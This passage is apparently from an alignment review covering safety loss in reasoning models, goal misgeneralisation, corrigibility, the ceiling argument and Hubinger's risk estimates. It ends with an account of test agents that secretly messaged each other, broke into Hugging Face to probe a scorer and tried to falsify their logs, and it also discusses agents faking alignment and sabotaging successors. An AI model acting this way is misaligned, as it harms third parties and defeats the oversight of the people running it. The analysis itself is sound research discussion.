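Of the three explanations, the shift towards compliance has the most direct support, and excuses probably contribute too. Shallowness is harder to assess because it predicts little except that refusals are easy to lose.

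### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Most of the models above learned to reason from worked solutions. Reinforcement learning may weaken existing values less. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can improve reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five tests with adversarial requests.

The formula that Li and Liu derived for ideal training with a penalty on drift suggests why. A program that marks mathematics gives no reward for either refusing or complying with a harmful request, so R(a) and R(b) are equal and the last term disappears:

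log(q(refuse)/q(comply)) = log(p(refuse)/p(comply))

The odds of refusing therefore stay the same. Real training does not guarantee this, because an update on one problem can change a model's answers to others, as Nguyen and colleagues found. Yong and Bach found a high rate of harmful answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. But they acknowledge that the one other model they list as trained only this way had first been through distillation, so the counter-evidence is limited to one model.

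A reasoning model can give fairly few unsafe answers after full post-training. Latif and colleagues studied two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, one trained to think before answering and one to answer directly. On one safety test, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the thinking version 7.6% and the direct version 3.9%. The two versions were trained on different data, so the gap between them may not be due to reasoning.

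These before-and-after comparisons all use models with at most 32 billion parameters. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with up to 235 billion parameters. It warns that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety, yet its three safest models were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. A ranking of finished models can't show how reasoning training changed any one of them, because their developers also gave them different safety training.

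### What a cheap repair proves

Yong and Bach needed only 50 of STAR-1's examples to keep s1.1's rate of harmful answers at 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability. They mixed these with the 1,000 reasoning examples and trained again from the original Qwen model, so they prevented the loss of safety rather than repairing it. Huang et al. and Wang et al. each used 1,000 examples to repair reasoning models that had already been trained.

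Another repair used only 30 prompts, but its training generated 90,000 responses. Latif and colleagues used the prompts, half of them harmless, to improve the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy's responses, moves the model's parameters towards the better copies, and keeps pulling them back towards their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. However, the result comes from a single run, and the same model judged the responses in both training and testing.

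Zhu and colleagues added a penalty during reasoning training for any movement along the direction that separates refusing from complying:

loss = ordinary loss + γ · (average over chosen layers of d²)

Here d is the movement in a layer and γ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty brought harmful responses back to about their original level, 10.0% for the smaller model and 11.3% for the larger. The training itself needed no safety examples, but finding the direction took 520 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant reply. The larger model also became less likely to think at length, so some of its safety may have come from learning that habit less fully.

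Such small repairs work because the model can already recognize harmful requests. Fifty examples are too few to teach it that, but they can get it to use that ability. This is elicitation in the same sense as with LIMA, and it has the same limits. About 37% of the repaired s1.1's safe responses still contained an excuse for helping that the model then didn't act on. The model also still gave harmful answers to 19.7% of requests disguised to get past its safeguards. More of the same data would probably not have helped much, because a Llama model trained on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples still gave harmful answers to 21.4% of such requests, compared with 24.6% for one trained on 50.

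The ease of the repair is also a reason to doubt that the models ever held the value. If reasoning training weakened a model's refusals and a little safety training restored them, the repair is welcome, but the next round of training might weaken them again. Huang and colleagues' results show that a thousand examples can undo a reasoning skill just as quickly, but this matters less because it is only an inconvenience if the model can still do the mathematics when made to work at length. Refusal training is meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, so its purpose is lost if the model still recognises those requests but helps anyway.

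A developer can repeat the repair after every round of training, as long as someone checks for the loss. The loss doesn't show up in reasoning scores. On all three reasoning tests Huang and colleagues used, s1.1 scored higher than the model it came from.

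## Whether errors in skills and errors in values correct themselves

A developer can look for lost restraint after each round of training and restore it, but will find only the faults that somebody thinks to test for. It would help if capable models tended to repair their own faults. Soares claims that capabilities generalise further than alignment. One reason to think so is that a capable model has an incentive to repair faulty skills but no similar incentive to repair faulty values. Other researchers expect alignment to generalise further, because they think judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

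### Why judging might be easier than doing

The optimists point first to reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model is often a large language model with one small extra layer, and developers put far less effort into it than into the system it trains. If that little effort is enough to tell good answers from bad ones, judging can't be very hard. Language models also judge ethical situations about as well as people seem to, which is unsurprising given how much people write about their values.

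But the small layer works with features that the large model has already computed. Its size shows that the large model represents something close to what people approve of, but is little evidence of how accurate the scores are in unfamiliar cases. Improving a skill can also take an equally small addition. Morris and colleagues got about two-thirds of the available improvement on harder mathematics tests by training 13 parameters.

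Caution is also easier with values than with skills. An agent that isn't sure whether an outcome would be good can treat it as bad and usually lose little, but if it doesn't know how to build a bridge, it has to try things in a sensible order. Caution of this kind depends on the agent knowing that it is unsure, so it doesn't help with the garage model that overcharges whenever nobody could find out (profile C), which isn't unsure. Holding back can also do harm, for instance when someone asks for help with a medical emergency.

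A more general reason comes from computer science, where checking a solution often takes much less work than finding one. Proofs are the standard example, but they are easy to check because mathematicians have agreed on the rules. There are no such rules for deciding whether a repair quote is fair. Someone has to know what is wrong with the car and what fairness requires.

The optimists also appeal to human experience. Most people's problems come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it, and rarely from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. But these observations are about how well people know their own wants. A toddler who grabs another child's toy already knows what she wants, whereas alignment is more like getting her to care what the other child wants.

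The optimists add two caveats. First, a system trained directly against a reward model may find answers that the reward model overrates, especially when the system is much more capable than the reward model and nothing keeps it close to its original behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar failure with human judges, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at producing correct answers. Second, nobody fully understands how training on a reward model's scores turns into values in the system being trained. This is a large gap in the argument, since an accurate judge is useful only if the system it trains acts in line with its judgments.

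### Why only skills might repair themselves

The opposing argument is that reasoning well improves a model's score on almost any task, so even a badly designed task tends to make a model more capable. If an engineer accidentally trained a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of a collection of weather records, the model would learn less about the weather but would still know more than before. Rewards for good values have to be much more precise. If raters slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training will make the model agreeable. A model that really cared about people might even score a little worse than an indifferent one on a long series of mathematics problems, if it spent some of its reasoning on whether this was the best use of its time.

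The next part of the argument is that a model can correct some errors in its skills after training. Suppose a model has seen too many logarithm problems with answers that begin with 2. It has learned to calculate logarithms, but it has also picked up a habit of starting the answer with 2. The habit does no harm with the base-10 logarithm of 500, which is 2.699, but it leads the model to write 2.699 for the logarithm of 5,000, which is 3.699. The model could catch the mistake by raising 10 to the power of 2.699, which gives 500. If it doesn't check and uses the number to calculate a difference in sound level, it gets 27 decibels where a meter shows 37. A model that wants its project to work has a reason to track down the discrepancy, and once it finds the habit, it can allow for it without a trainer's help. To do this, the model has to see the result, and the rest of its reasoning has to be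 good enough to find the fault.

Suppose that developers try to train a model to be nice, but the raters give slightly higher marks to flattery. The model comes to value seeming nice and also making users psychologically dependent on it. This second desire doesn't cause errors in its calculations, and dependent users may well give it good ratings. If the model later notices the desire, whether it tries to get rid of it depends on what else it values. It may find that it dislikes flattering people, but it may also find that it dislikes being nice, or merge the two desires into some new trait. Whichever it chooses, it will see the change as an improvement by its own standards.

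A simple planning agent makes the difference more exact. In situation s, it chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V̂(s′)

Here P̂ is the agent's estimate of how likely the action is to lead to result s′, and V̂ is its estimate of how good that result would be. After acting, the agent sees the result and can correct P̂, but it doesn't see how good the result was, so V̂ stays the same unless somebody supplies a reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that correcting P̂ can make things worse if V̂ is biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

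### Agents that keep the skill and pursue the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue an unintended goal. The agents were small neural networks that played simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the player runs from left to right past monsters and other obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

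An agent that ignores the coin still collects it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the trained agent got it only 3.6 percentage points more often. The researchers thought that even this small advantage might come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

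The wrong goal an agent learns can also be a means to the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to collect keys and open chests, but rewarded it only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so finding more keys let the agent open more chests. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

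To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, they compared two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal R, and the other is that it was following a fixed policy with no goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is an average over possible goals, weighted by how plausible each goal η(R) was beforehand:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

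If this average is higher than the corresponding average over policies without a goal, and the agent still gets little reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent which walked to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 7% for an agent that got stuck. Computing these averages is impractical in anything much more complex. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check, scoring agents on the wrong goal as well as the right one. Agents that did badly on the right goal still had enough skill to pursue the wrong one, though the researchers had never rewarded it.

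One of the CoinRun results bears directly on the claim that judging is easier than doing. The agent has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and an actor, which learns from those estimates which moves to make. The critic gave high values to positions near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned the wrong goal, and the actor didn't follow even that one. A critic in a video game is very different from a moral judge, but the result shows that training one part of a system on another's judgements doesn't guarantee that the two will agree in new situations.

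The obstacles in these experiments varied from one training level to the next but the coin's position never did, so the results don't show that skills naturally generalise better than goals. Langosco and colleagues note that agents trained in less varied environments tend to memorise sequences of moves, in which case the skill fails as well. The goal also generalised much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. A maze agent kept heading for the corner where it had usually found cheese unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

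These experiments don't test self-correction either, because in the main tests the agents never saw the new levels during training and couldn't learn from their failures. However, one agent in *CoinRun* kept learning in the new levels without reward information, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. An agent can therefore sometimes find the intended goal without further rewards, at least if its training method is designed for that.

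### How long a learned goal lasts

If nothing corrects a wrong goal from outside, it may also survive later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

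The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. After training on a second object, agents still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued the shared feature more and learned less about the new one. The order of training could therefore considerably change what an agent ended up pursuing.

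Shape usually mattered more than colour in these experiments, but colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. There, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both choices fit the training equally well, so which one an agent makes depends on the details of the network and the images.

### The same failure in language models

There is less evidence from language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early case in which researchers tested Gopher on evaluating arithmetic expressions. Gopher was supposed to ask for the value of any unknown variable, but when there were none it still asked a needless question, apparently because it had learned always to ask at least one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a more speculative case. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave competent answers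 to questions about how to commit crimes, perhaps because it had learned to be informative in general. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralisation with the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. The insecure-code experiments fit goal misgeneralisation less closely, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to do something bad.

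Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of each of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

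The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer them, but it now nearly always spoke as Alice. Training on label B gave the opposite result. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

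In another version, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled the questions with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 questions improved the answers for 2025 but left those for 2026 and 2027 poor. Further training on 2026 questions fixed the answers for 2026 but not for 2027, so a developer who kept repairing such a model would always be a year behind.

The researchers built these failures in on purpose and say natural ones may look quite different. The experiments show that training can succeed on every task it covers while making behaviour elsewhere worse, but not how often this happens.

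Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a toy model of the process, and the result is worrying for value profiles that fit the same examples. Let wᵢ be the share of the time that a model follows profile i, rᵢ the average reward for that profile, and R̄ the average reward overall. Under reinforcement learning, the strength ηᵢ of each profile, from which its share is calculated, changes at the rate

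dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄)

If two profiles earn the same reward, training strengthens the more common one faster. Suppose the garage model starts out overcharging openly 40% of the time, following profile C another 40%, and following profile H, which is always honest, the remaining 20%. Training rewards C and H equally and gives open overcharging nothing. By the time open overcharging has fallen to 1%, C has grown to about 88% and H has shrunk to about 11%. The odds of C over H have risen from 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1, even though H never did worse than C. Updating by Bayes' rule on the same examples would have left the odds unchanged.

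The effect would favour H just as strongly if H started ahead. A good start from pretraining could therefore matter more than it first appears. Real models don't contain a few fixed profiles with separate strengths, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

### Skills without feedback and values with it

The claim that errors in skills correct themselves is most convincing when failure is quick and obvious, as when a program crashes. A model that forecasts events decades ahead, or decides which research questions are worth years of work, may get no useful feedback until it is too late to learn from it. People who give feedback can also reward a convincing answer over a correct one, as in the experiment with human evaluators, and then the skill doesn't improve.

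Checking each step separately is only a partial solution. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews process reward models, which score a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics, and it doesn't show that they can detect an agent that takes sound steps towards the wrong objective over a long task, where even a small difference from the intended objective can affect many later actions.

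A model also has a reason to fix a faulty skill only if the fault interferes with its goals. If its goal is high ratings and overconfident answers get them, it has no reason to become better calibrated. Part of an apparent error in skill may therefore persist because of an error in values.

Outside pressure and reflection may sometimes correct errors in values. A garage that overcharges may lose customers when they find out, but that teaches it to avoid being found out, as profile C already does. Reflection may help more. A model that values honesty and notices that it flatters people may resolve the conflict between these two values by flattering them less. People have changed their minds about serious moral questions in roughly this way. But the result depends on which value is stronger to begin with, so reflection is most likely to help a model whose values are already mostly good. A capable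 agent also has a reason to protect whatever goals it has, which would make its values harder to change, whether they are good or bad.

### Wanting to be corrected

Corrigibility is one value that could in principle help to repair errors in the others. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that an agent with a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences will prefer to build successors that share the distortion. A corrigible agent will instead prefer successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, even if it doesn't know exactly what those are. Agents that start anywhere near corrigibility should therefore move closer to what the overseer wants, which Christiano calls a broad basin of attraction.

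*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects to this picture. It describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find a problem, work out its cause and design a fix. Corrigibility is necessary because an agent without it would have an incentive to interfere. On this description, the engineers make the improvements and a corrigible agent merely lets them work, so a fault they can't find or understand would remain.

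The model also has to learn to want correction. Training examples can't easily distinguish a model that wants correction from one that accepts it because resistance would fail, because both shut down when asked. No one has a reliable way to measure the motive. The podcaster Robert Wiblin describes a guest's proposal to make corrigibility a model's only objective, with no separate moral values, and to reward behaviour such as giving up power. The guest argues that current training works against this, because nearly every training run also rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources. Removing the competing objectives should make the target simpler, but the model would then have no objection of its own if the person controlling it wanted something terrible.

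Training can move models partway in this direction. The self-preservation spec in *Model Spec Midtraining* made models much less likely to do harm to avoid being replaced, but the test didn't measure whether they would accept correction of their values.

A less ambitious approach is to vary the training more, as with the randomly placed coins. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests including decisions such as whether to evade human control and what to do with an opportunity to run the world. It warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Developers would also have to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's position was the misleading feature because they had arranged it themselves.

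## Human values in systems more capable than humans

Once developers know that a feature of their training is misleading, they can vary it, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin's position. They can't do this for situations nobody yet knows how to set up, such as those that a system far more capable than any person could face.

### The ceiling argument

Elicitation can bring out a considerate character in a base model because its training text describes many considerate people. Everyone described there had human abilities. A dishonest mechanic could lie about a brake pad, but could not tell at a glance which true statements would persuade almost any customer to accept an expensive repair. Reinforcement learning can teach a model skills it could not show before, so later training may produce abilities of that kind. So far, the good behaviour that developers have elicited has mostly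 had to guide the use of roughly human-level skills. There is no evidence yet that it will guide how a model uses skills beyond those of everyone in the pretraining text.

This is the strongest form of the ceiling argument because it doesn't depend on current models being secretly bad. Someone can accept that a model holds human values quite firmly today and still ask why it should keep them once it is more capable.

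One sceptic about relying on personas for safety suggests thinking of the base model as a collection of many small rules for predicting the next word. Pretraining gives the rules that predict human writers a lot of influence and the others almost none. Fine-tuning on a few helpful answers works quickly because it only shifts influence among rules that already have a lot. But no rule has gained influence by predicting a real superintelligence (a system far better than people at nearly everything), because no such system has written anything. Reinforcement learning would have to strengthen new rules, and these may have little to do with the rules that portray kind people.

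The sceptic also expects reinforcement learning to weaken the human-like rules. Suppose a model usually reasons about as well as an exceptionally able person, with some attempts better than that and some worse. The rules learned from human authors will have contributed more to the worse attempts, because the training text contains many authors who reason at that level and none who reason as well as the better attempts. Rewarding the better attempts then reduces the influence of those rules.

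Nobody has shown that training works like this. The rules a model uses to solve equations may be largely separate from those that determine how it treats people. If so, rewarding better mathematics would leave the latter mostly unchanged. Another participant in the same discussion expects training to strengthen traits such as diligence and weaken habits such as getting distracted. That would change the model's character but not necessarily make it less kind.

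Some novels describe kind superintelligences, such as the ones that run the society in Iain Banks's Culture books. A sceptic would say that a model learns from them only how a human novelist imagines such a being. That seems right about skill, since no novel contains the reasoning of a real superintelligence, but it is less convincing about values. The synthetic stories that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining were also invented, and they greatly changed how often a model chose the bad option in a test. However, those stories involved choices that any reader could follow.

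### Why human values might be enough

The best answer to the ceiling argument is that developers want human values, not superhuman ones. Designing a new pathogen may take more biology than any person knows, but seeing that it would be wrong to release it takes only ordinary decency, which is described in thousands of books. A system needs skills beyond the base model's ceiling to do things that nobody has done before, but its values may never need to pass that ceiling. If that is right, the ceiling matters much less for alignment than for capability, however far skills grow.

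A value can also refer to people instead of listing the right response to every situation. An instruction to do what people would want after long reflection means the same thing whatever options a system has. An exchange about Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, suggests that such an instruction could also take very little information to state. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls most current models pretty well aligned. He thinks he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after such reflection over what a median human would want, if he had to choose.

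One critic replied that Claude had covered no more than a millionth of the distance to a human in this respect. Evan Hubinger answered that much depends on how the reflection works, and that he expected Claude to defer to a reasonable process for finding out what people would want. Another participant objected that, by that standard, a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would do even better. The first critic estimated that adding about 30 bits, roughly an instruction to do what humanity would want, would be enough for Claude 3 Opus, and that GPT-2, a far weaker model, would need 31. Both estimates depend on a very generous process for working out what the instruction implies. The critic thinks that nobody has that process or the right 30 bits, and that nobody could safely test an attempt at them.

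A half-kilobyte program can bring out school mathematics in a model because the model already contains nearly everything the program refers to. The phrase "what people would want on reflection" is just as short, but the model would have to work out what it implies, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check the result against.

### Familiar values and unfamiliar powers

Even a system that holds ordinary human values has to apply them to options that no person has had. Suppose the honest mechanic gains the ability to foresee how each customer will react to any wording of a quote. Two wordings are both true and offer the same fair price, but 90% of customers would accept one and only 40% would accept the other. It is unclear whether choosing the first is honest, because people worked out their ideas of honesty when they could rarely foresee the effect of their words so well. One natural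 extension of those ideas permits any true wording, another requires the wording that leaves the customer best informed, and a third requires the mechanic to disclose the ability. All three fit nearly everything people have written about honest tradesmen. That text contains the right values but leaves open how to extend them, much as a thousand examples leave several value profiles open.

Caution helps with some unfamiliar powers because a system can decline to use them. But the mechanic has to choose a wording, and already knows what each one will do. A system could also ask people what they prefer, which works as long as they understand the options well enough to answer. Hubinger thinks they still can. In his view, reviewers sometimes need a model's help with a transcript because it is long, but they are still capable of understanding it. If a system's reasoning becomes too complex for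 anyone to follow, people will no longer have a reliable way to tell a good decision from a bad one.

The sceptic about personas also worries about how values change as abilities grow. A person who became far more intelligent would revise some values in the light of new experience. Training a model on large numbers of programming and mathematics problems is a very different process, so the sceptic doubts that it would lead to the same values except by luck.

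Critics made two good objections. One pointed out that people have never seen a kind superintelligence either, so making humans more intelligent would involve the same leap. A lack of examples therefore can't settle the matter alone, though this doesn't make the leap safe for AI. Another critic said that developers don't work blindly, because they check the result of each attempt and adjust the next one. This is true as long as they can see the results.

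Text also records how people have extended their values to new situations. Organ transplants and nuclear weapons created options that earlier moral writing did not cover, and people argued about both at length. A model trained on these arguments may have learned something about how people reach new judgements, as well as the judgements themselves. But most of those arguments were between people who could understand the choices and had years to think about them.

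### Hubinger's three routes to catastrophe

In a talk in early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three problems would be catastrophic. When he revisited the problems in November 2025, he revised only one estimate.

| Problem | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned agent | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | No new figure |
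| Reinforcement learning on long tasks creates a misaligned agent | 20–25% | No new figure |

He doesn't combine the estimates. If the three problems were independent, the 2024 figures would imply about a 32% to 43% chance that at least one would be catastrophic. But the problems may well be linked, since a good way to detect misaligned personas might also help with the agents in the last row.

He lowered the first estimate because much larger models still behave like text predictors, without aims of their own. This supports part of the optimists' case, since pretraining seems to be a fairly safe starting point.

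The second problem has already appeared in tests, where models misbehaved after ordinary training. Hubinger considers these easy cases because the models wrote down their bad reasoning, misbehaved in obvious ways and were fooled by invented scenarios. Jan Leike, whom Hubinger thanks for comments, has similarly said that alignment is still on "easy mode".

Hubinger expects the cases to become harder as models improve. A weak model portrays a superintelligence badly, and reinforcement learning favours characters the model can portray well. Many of these characters have traits from fiction about AI, and a bad one may do something theatrical, such as blackmail. A stronger model can better portray how it predicts a real superintelligence would behave, so training may begin to favour characters based on that prediction. If such a character were misaligned, it could be much better at hiding its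 misalignment.

One commenter doubts that training would lead to a misaligned superintelligent character, because pretraining text contains no real examples of one. The commenter expects bad personas to stay at about human level and to misbehave in ways that people can check. On this view, a malicious superintelligence would be hard to elicit for the same reason that a kind one is. Hubinger replies that the change would be gradual and that developers will be applying a great deal of training pressure.

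Hubinger is most worried about the third problem. Developers have a financial reason to train systems for long tasks, such as running a company, and these tasks reward gathering resources and influence. He thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning mostly brings out a persona the base model already has, and that this was still largely true of models in late 2025. Enough training on long tasks would instead create an agent that consistently pursues its own goals. Most such agents would pretend to be aligned during training to keep their goals, and rewards based only on results would no longer correct them.

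He had seen little training of this sort by then, but he thought developers were heading towards it. His example was Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a business. Training on such a task would reward acquiring resources and staying in operation.

The claim about most agents is the weakest step. It may be true of most possible agents, but training starts with a model that has learned from people, and might never produce an agent typical of that set. The commenter makes this objection and expects a model that has learned to accept correction to keep accepting it. Developers can also inspect a model's written reasoning and internal activity, so they don't have to rely on results alone.

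The commenter hopes that each aligned model will help align the next, slightly more capable one. The commenter cites an experiment in which people without specialist knowledge worked with an AI system to supervise a model that knew more than they did. Another commenter thought this succeeded because the people and the system were good at different things, and that this advantage would disappear once AI systems were better than people at everything.

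Small risks of failure could also add up. If each model had a 98% chance of passing good values on to its successor, and no later model repaired a failure, ten handovers would all succeed about 82% of the time. Repairs would improve the odds, but a misaligned model might not make them. Hubinger worries that such a model could sabotage safety research and train its successor to share its aims.

### Learning from people and learning from consequences

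The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expects the problem to come from how future systems learn. In his view, an AI system can do something impressive either by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that bring about a result. A system that imitates people picks up their kindness along with their skills. One that searches for results tends to turn "it is bad to lie" into "it is bad to get caught lying", because it is penalized when it gets caught.

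Byrnes thinks language models owe nearly all of their ability to imitation, and that this is why they are mostly not ruthless. He also thinks imitation will eventually stop being enough. He asks people to imagine millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and to consider whether they would invent new sciences and industries, as people have done since the Stone Age with no outside help. To do so, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, their errors would pile up, so they would have to keep the ideas that worked. Over time, more and more of what they had learned would come from this selection, and human text would influence them less.

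He doesn't believe today's language models could do this. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of system, but his argument applies to either route. If he is right, the human values elicited from a language model could be real and still not matter much, because the systems that outdo people would have learned mainly from consequences.

People are a counterexample, since they plan, learn from results and have built a civilisation, and most are not ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system an equivalent. His critics think that language models may already have an equivalent. A model that has learned from people could set itself goals that fit its values and notice when success at a goal began to conflict with those values.

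One commenter thinks it more than 50% likely that early character training and regular upkeep will produce decent AI systems. They are more nervous about superintelligence but think the approach may work there too. Others suggest returning to character training between rounds of reinforcement learning to correct any drift. Another compares this to human evolution, in which being a trustworthy ally brought advantages, and notes that developers can watch an AI system far more closely than people can watch one another.

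Byrnes is right to distinguish how much pretraining's influence fades from how much computing is used at each stage. A company could use more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining and still leave most of what the model learned from text in place. Morris and colleagues observe that a mark of right or wrong carries very little information. But even a little information can change a disposition if it always favours the same side.

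In Li and Liu's formula for ideal training, the log odds between two kinds of behaviour shift by the difference in their rewards divided by β, the strength of the penalty on drift. Suppose a model initially exceeds its permissions 1% of the time and β is 0.1. If exceeding them and staying within them earn the same reward, the rate stays at 1%, however skilled the model becomes. If exceeding them earns 1 and staying within them earns 0.5, the rate rises to about 60%. If the task can't be done honestly, so that staying within its permissions earns the model 0, the rate rises to more than 99%.

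Real training is messier than this calculation, and a good grader would penalise the violations. But the calculation suggests that more skill doesn't by itself weaken a value. A value is most at risk when training rewards the model for acting against it, and long tasks with imperfect graders create more chances for this.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The main one was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release. During the tests, agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both from August, describe what happened. METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote its report with a researcher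 from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The agents were not supposed to communicate with each other. Some found a way to leave messages on an internal service, and about 1,200 eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

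According to METR, they did this mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but after reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each string. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their score.

The skills carried over very well. The agents could find weaknesses in systems that nobody had asked them to attack, work for days, divide up tasks and build on one another's discoveries. Some risked ruining their own task to get information for the group. Agents also researched ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The examples METR saw were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

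The restraints that failed were staying within the assigned task, leaving other people's systems alone and checking who had authority to give permission. In one case, an agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

Some agents still observed other restraints. A few left after reading the messages, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected to deceiving a real person. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

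METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack soon joined in. That figure probably overstates how willing a typical agent would have been. It counts only agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, so it leaves out those that looked at it and left. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in these tests also never used the board.

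### Absent, overridden or never engaged

The break-in fits the central worry of the ceiling argument, since the agents' skills were strong enough to cause serious trouble and their values didn't control those skills. It is a poor example of a situation beyond human judgement, because people have written a great deal about breaking into other people's property, and the agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. Their values failed well before they faced anything that required superhuman wisdom.

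One explanation is that the model never held the relevant values. It could have learned to recognise wrongdoing from text without acquiring much inclination to avoid it, like the reasoning models that classified harmful requests correctly and then answered them. But some agents refused, even though refusing meant less progress on their tasks. That is hard to explain if the model had no such inclination, though with so many agents, a few refusals could also be chance variation in the model's output.

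Alternatively, the model may have had the values, but something stronger overrode them. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The training rewarded this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have encouraged similar methods in the tests. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased during such a run, and OpenAI believes they began as a by-product of teaching agents to work together. METR reports that agents joined in partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Developers train models to be helpful, so one good value may have overridden another.

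The values might also have been present but not engaged. The agents had been told to attack software, without many of the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. When OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise its infrastructure in the same kind of test, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This suggests that the setting made a very large difference, but the model might have been following clearer rules rather than acting out of concern for other people. OpenAI also reports only the combined effect of the instructions and the software, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

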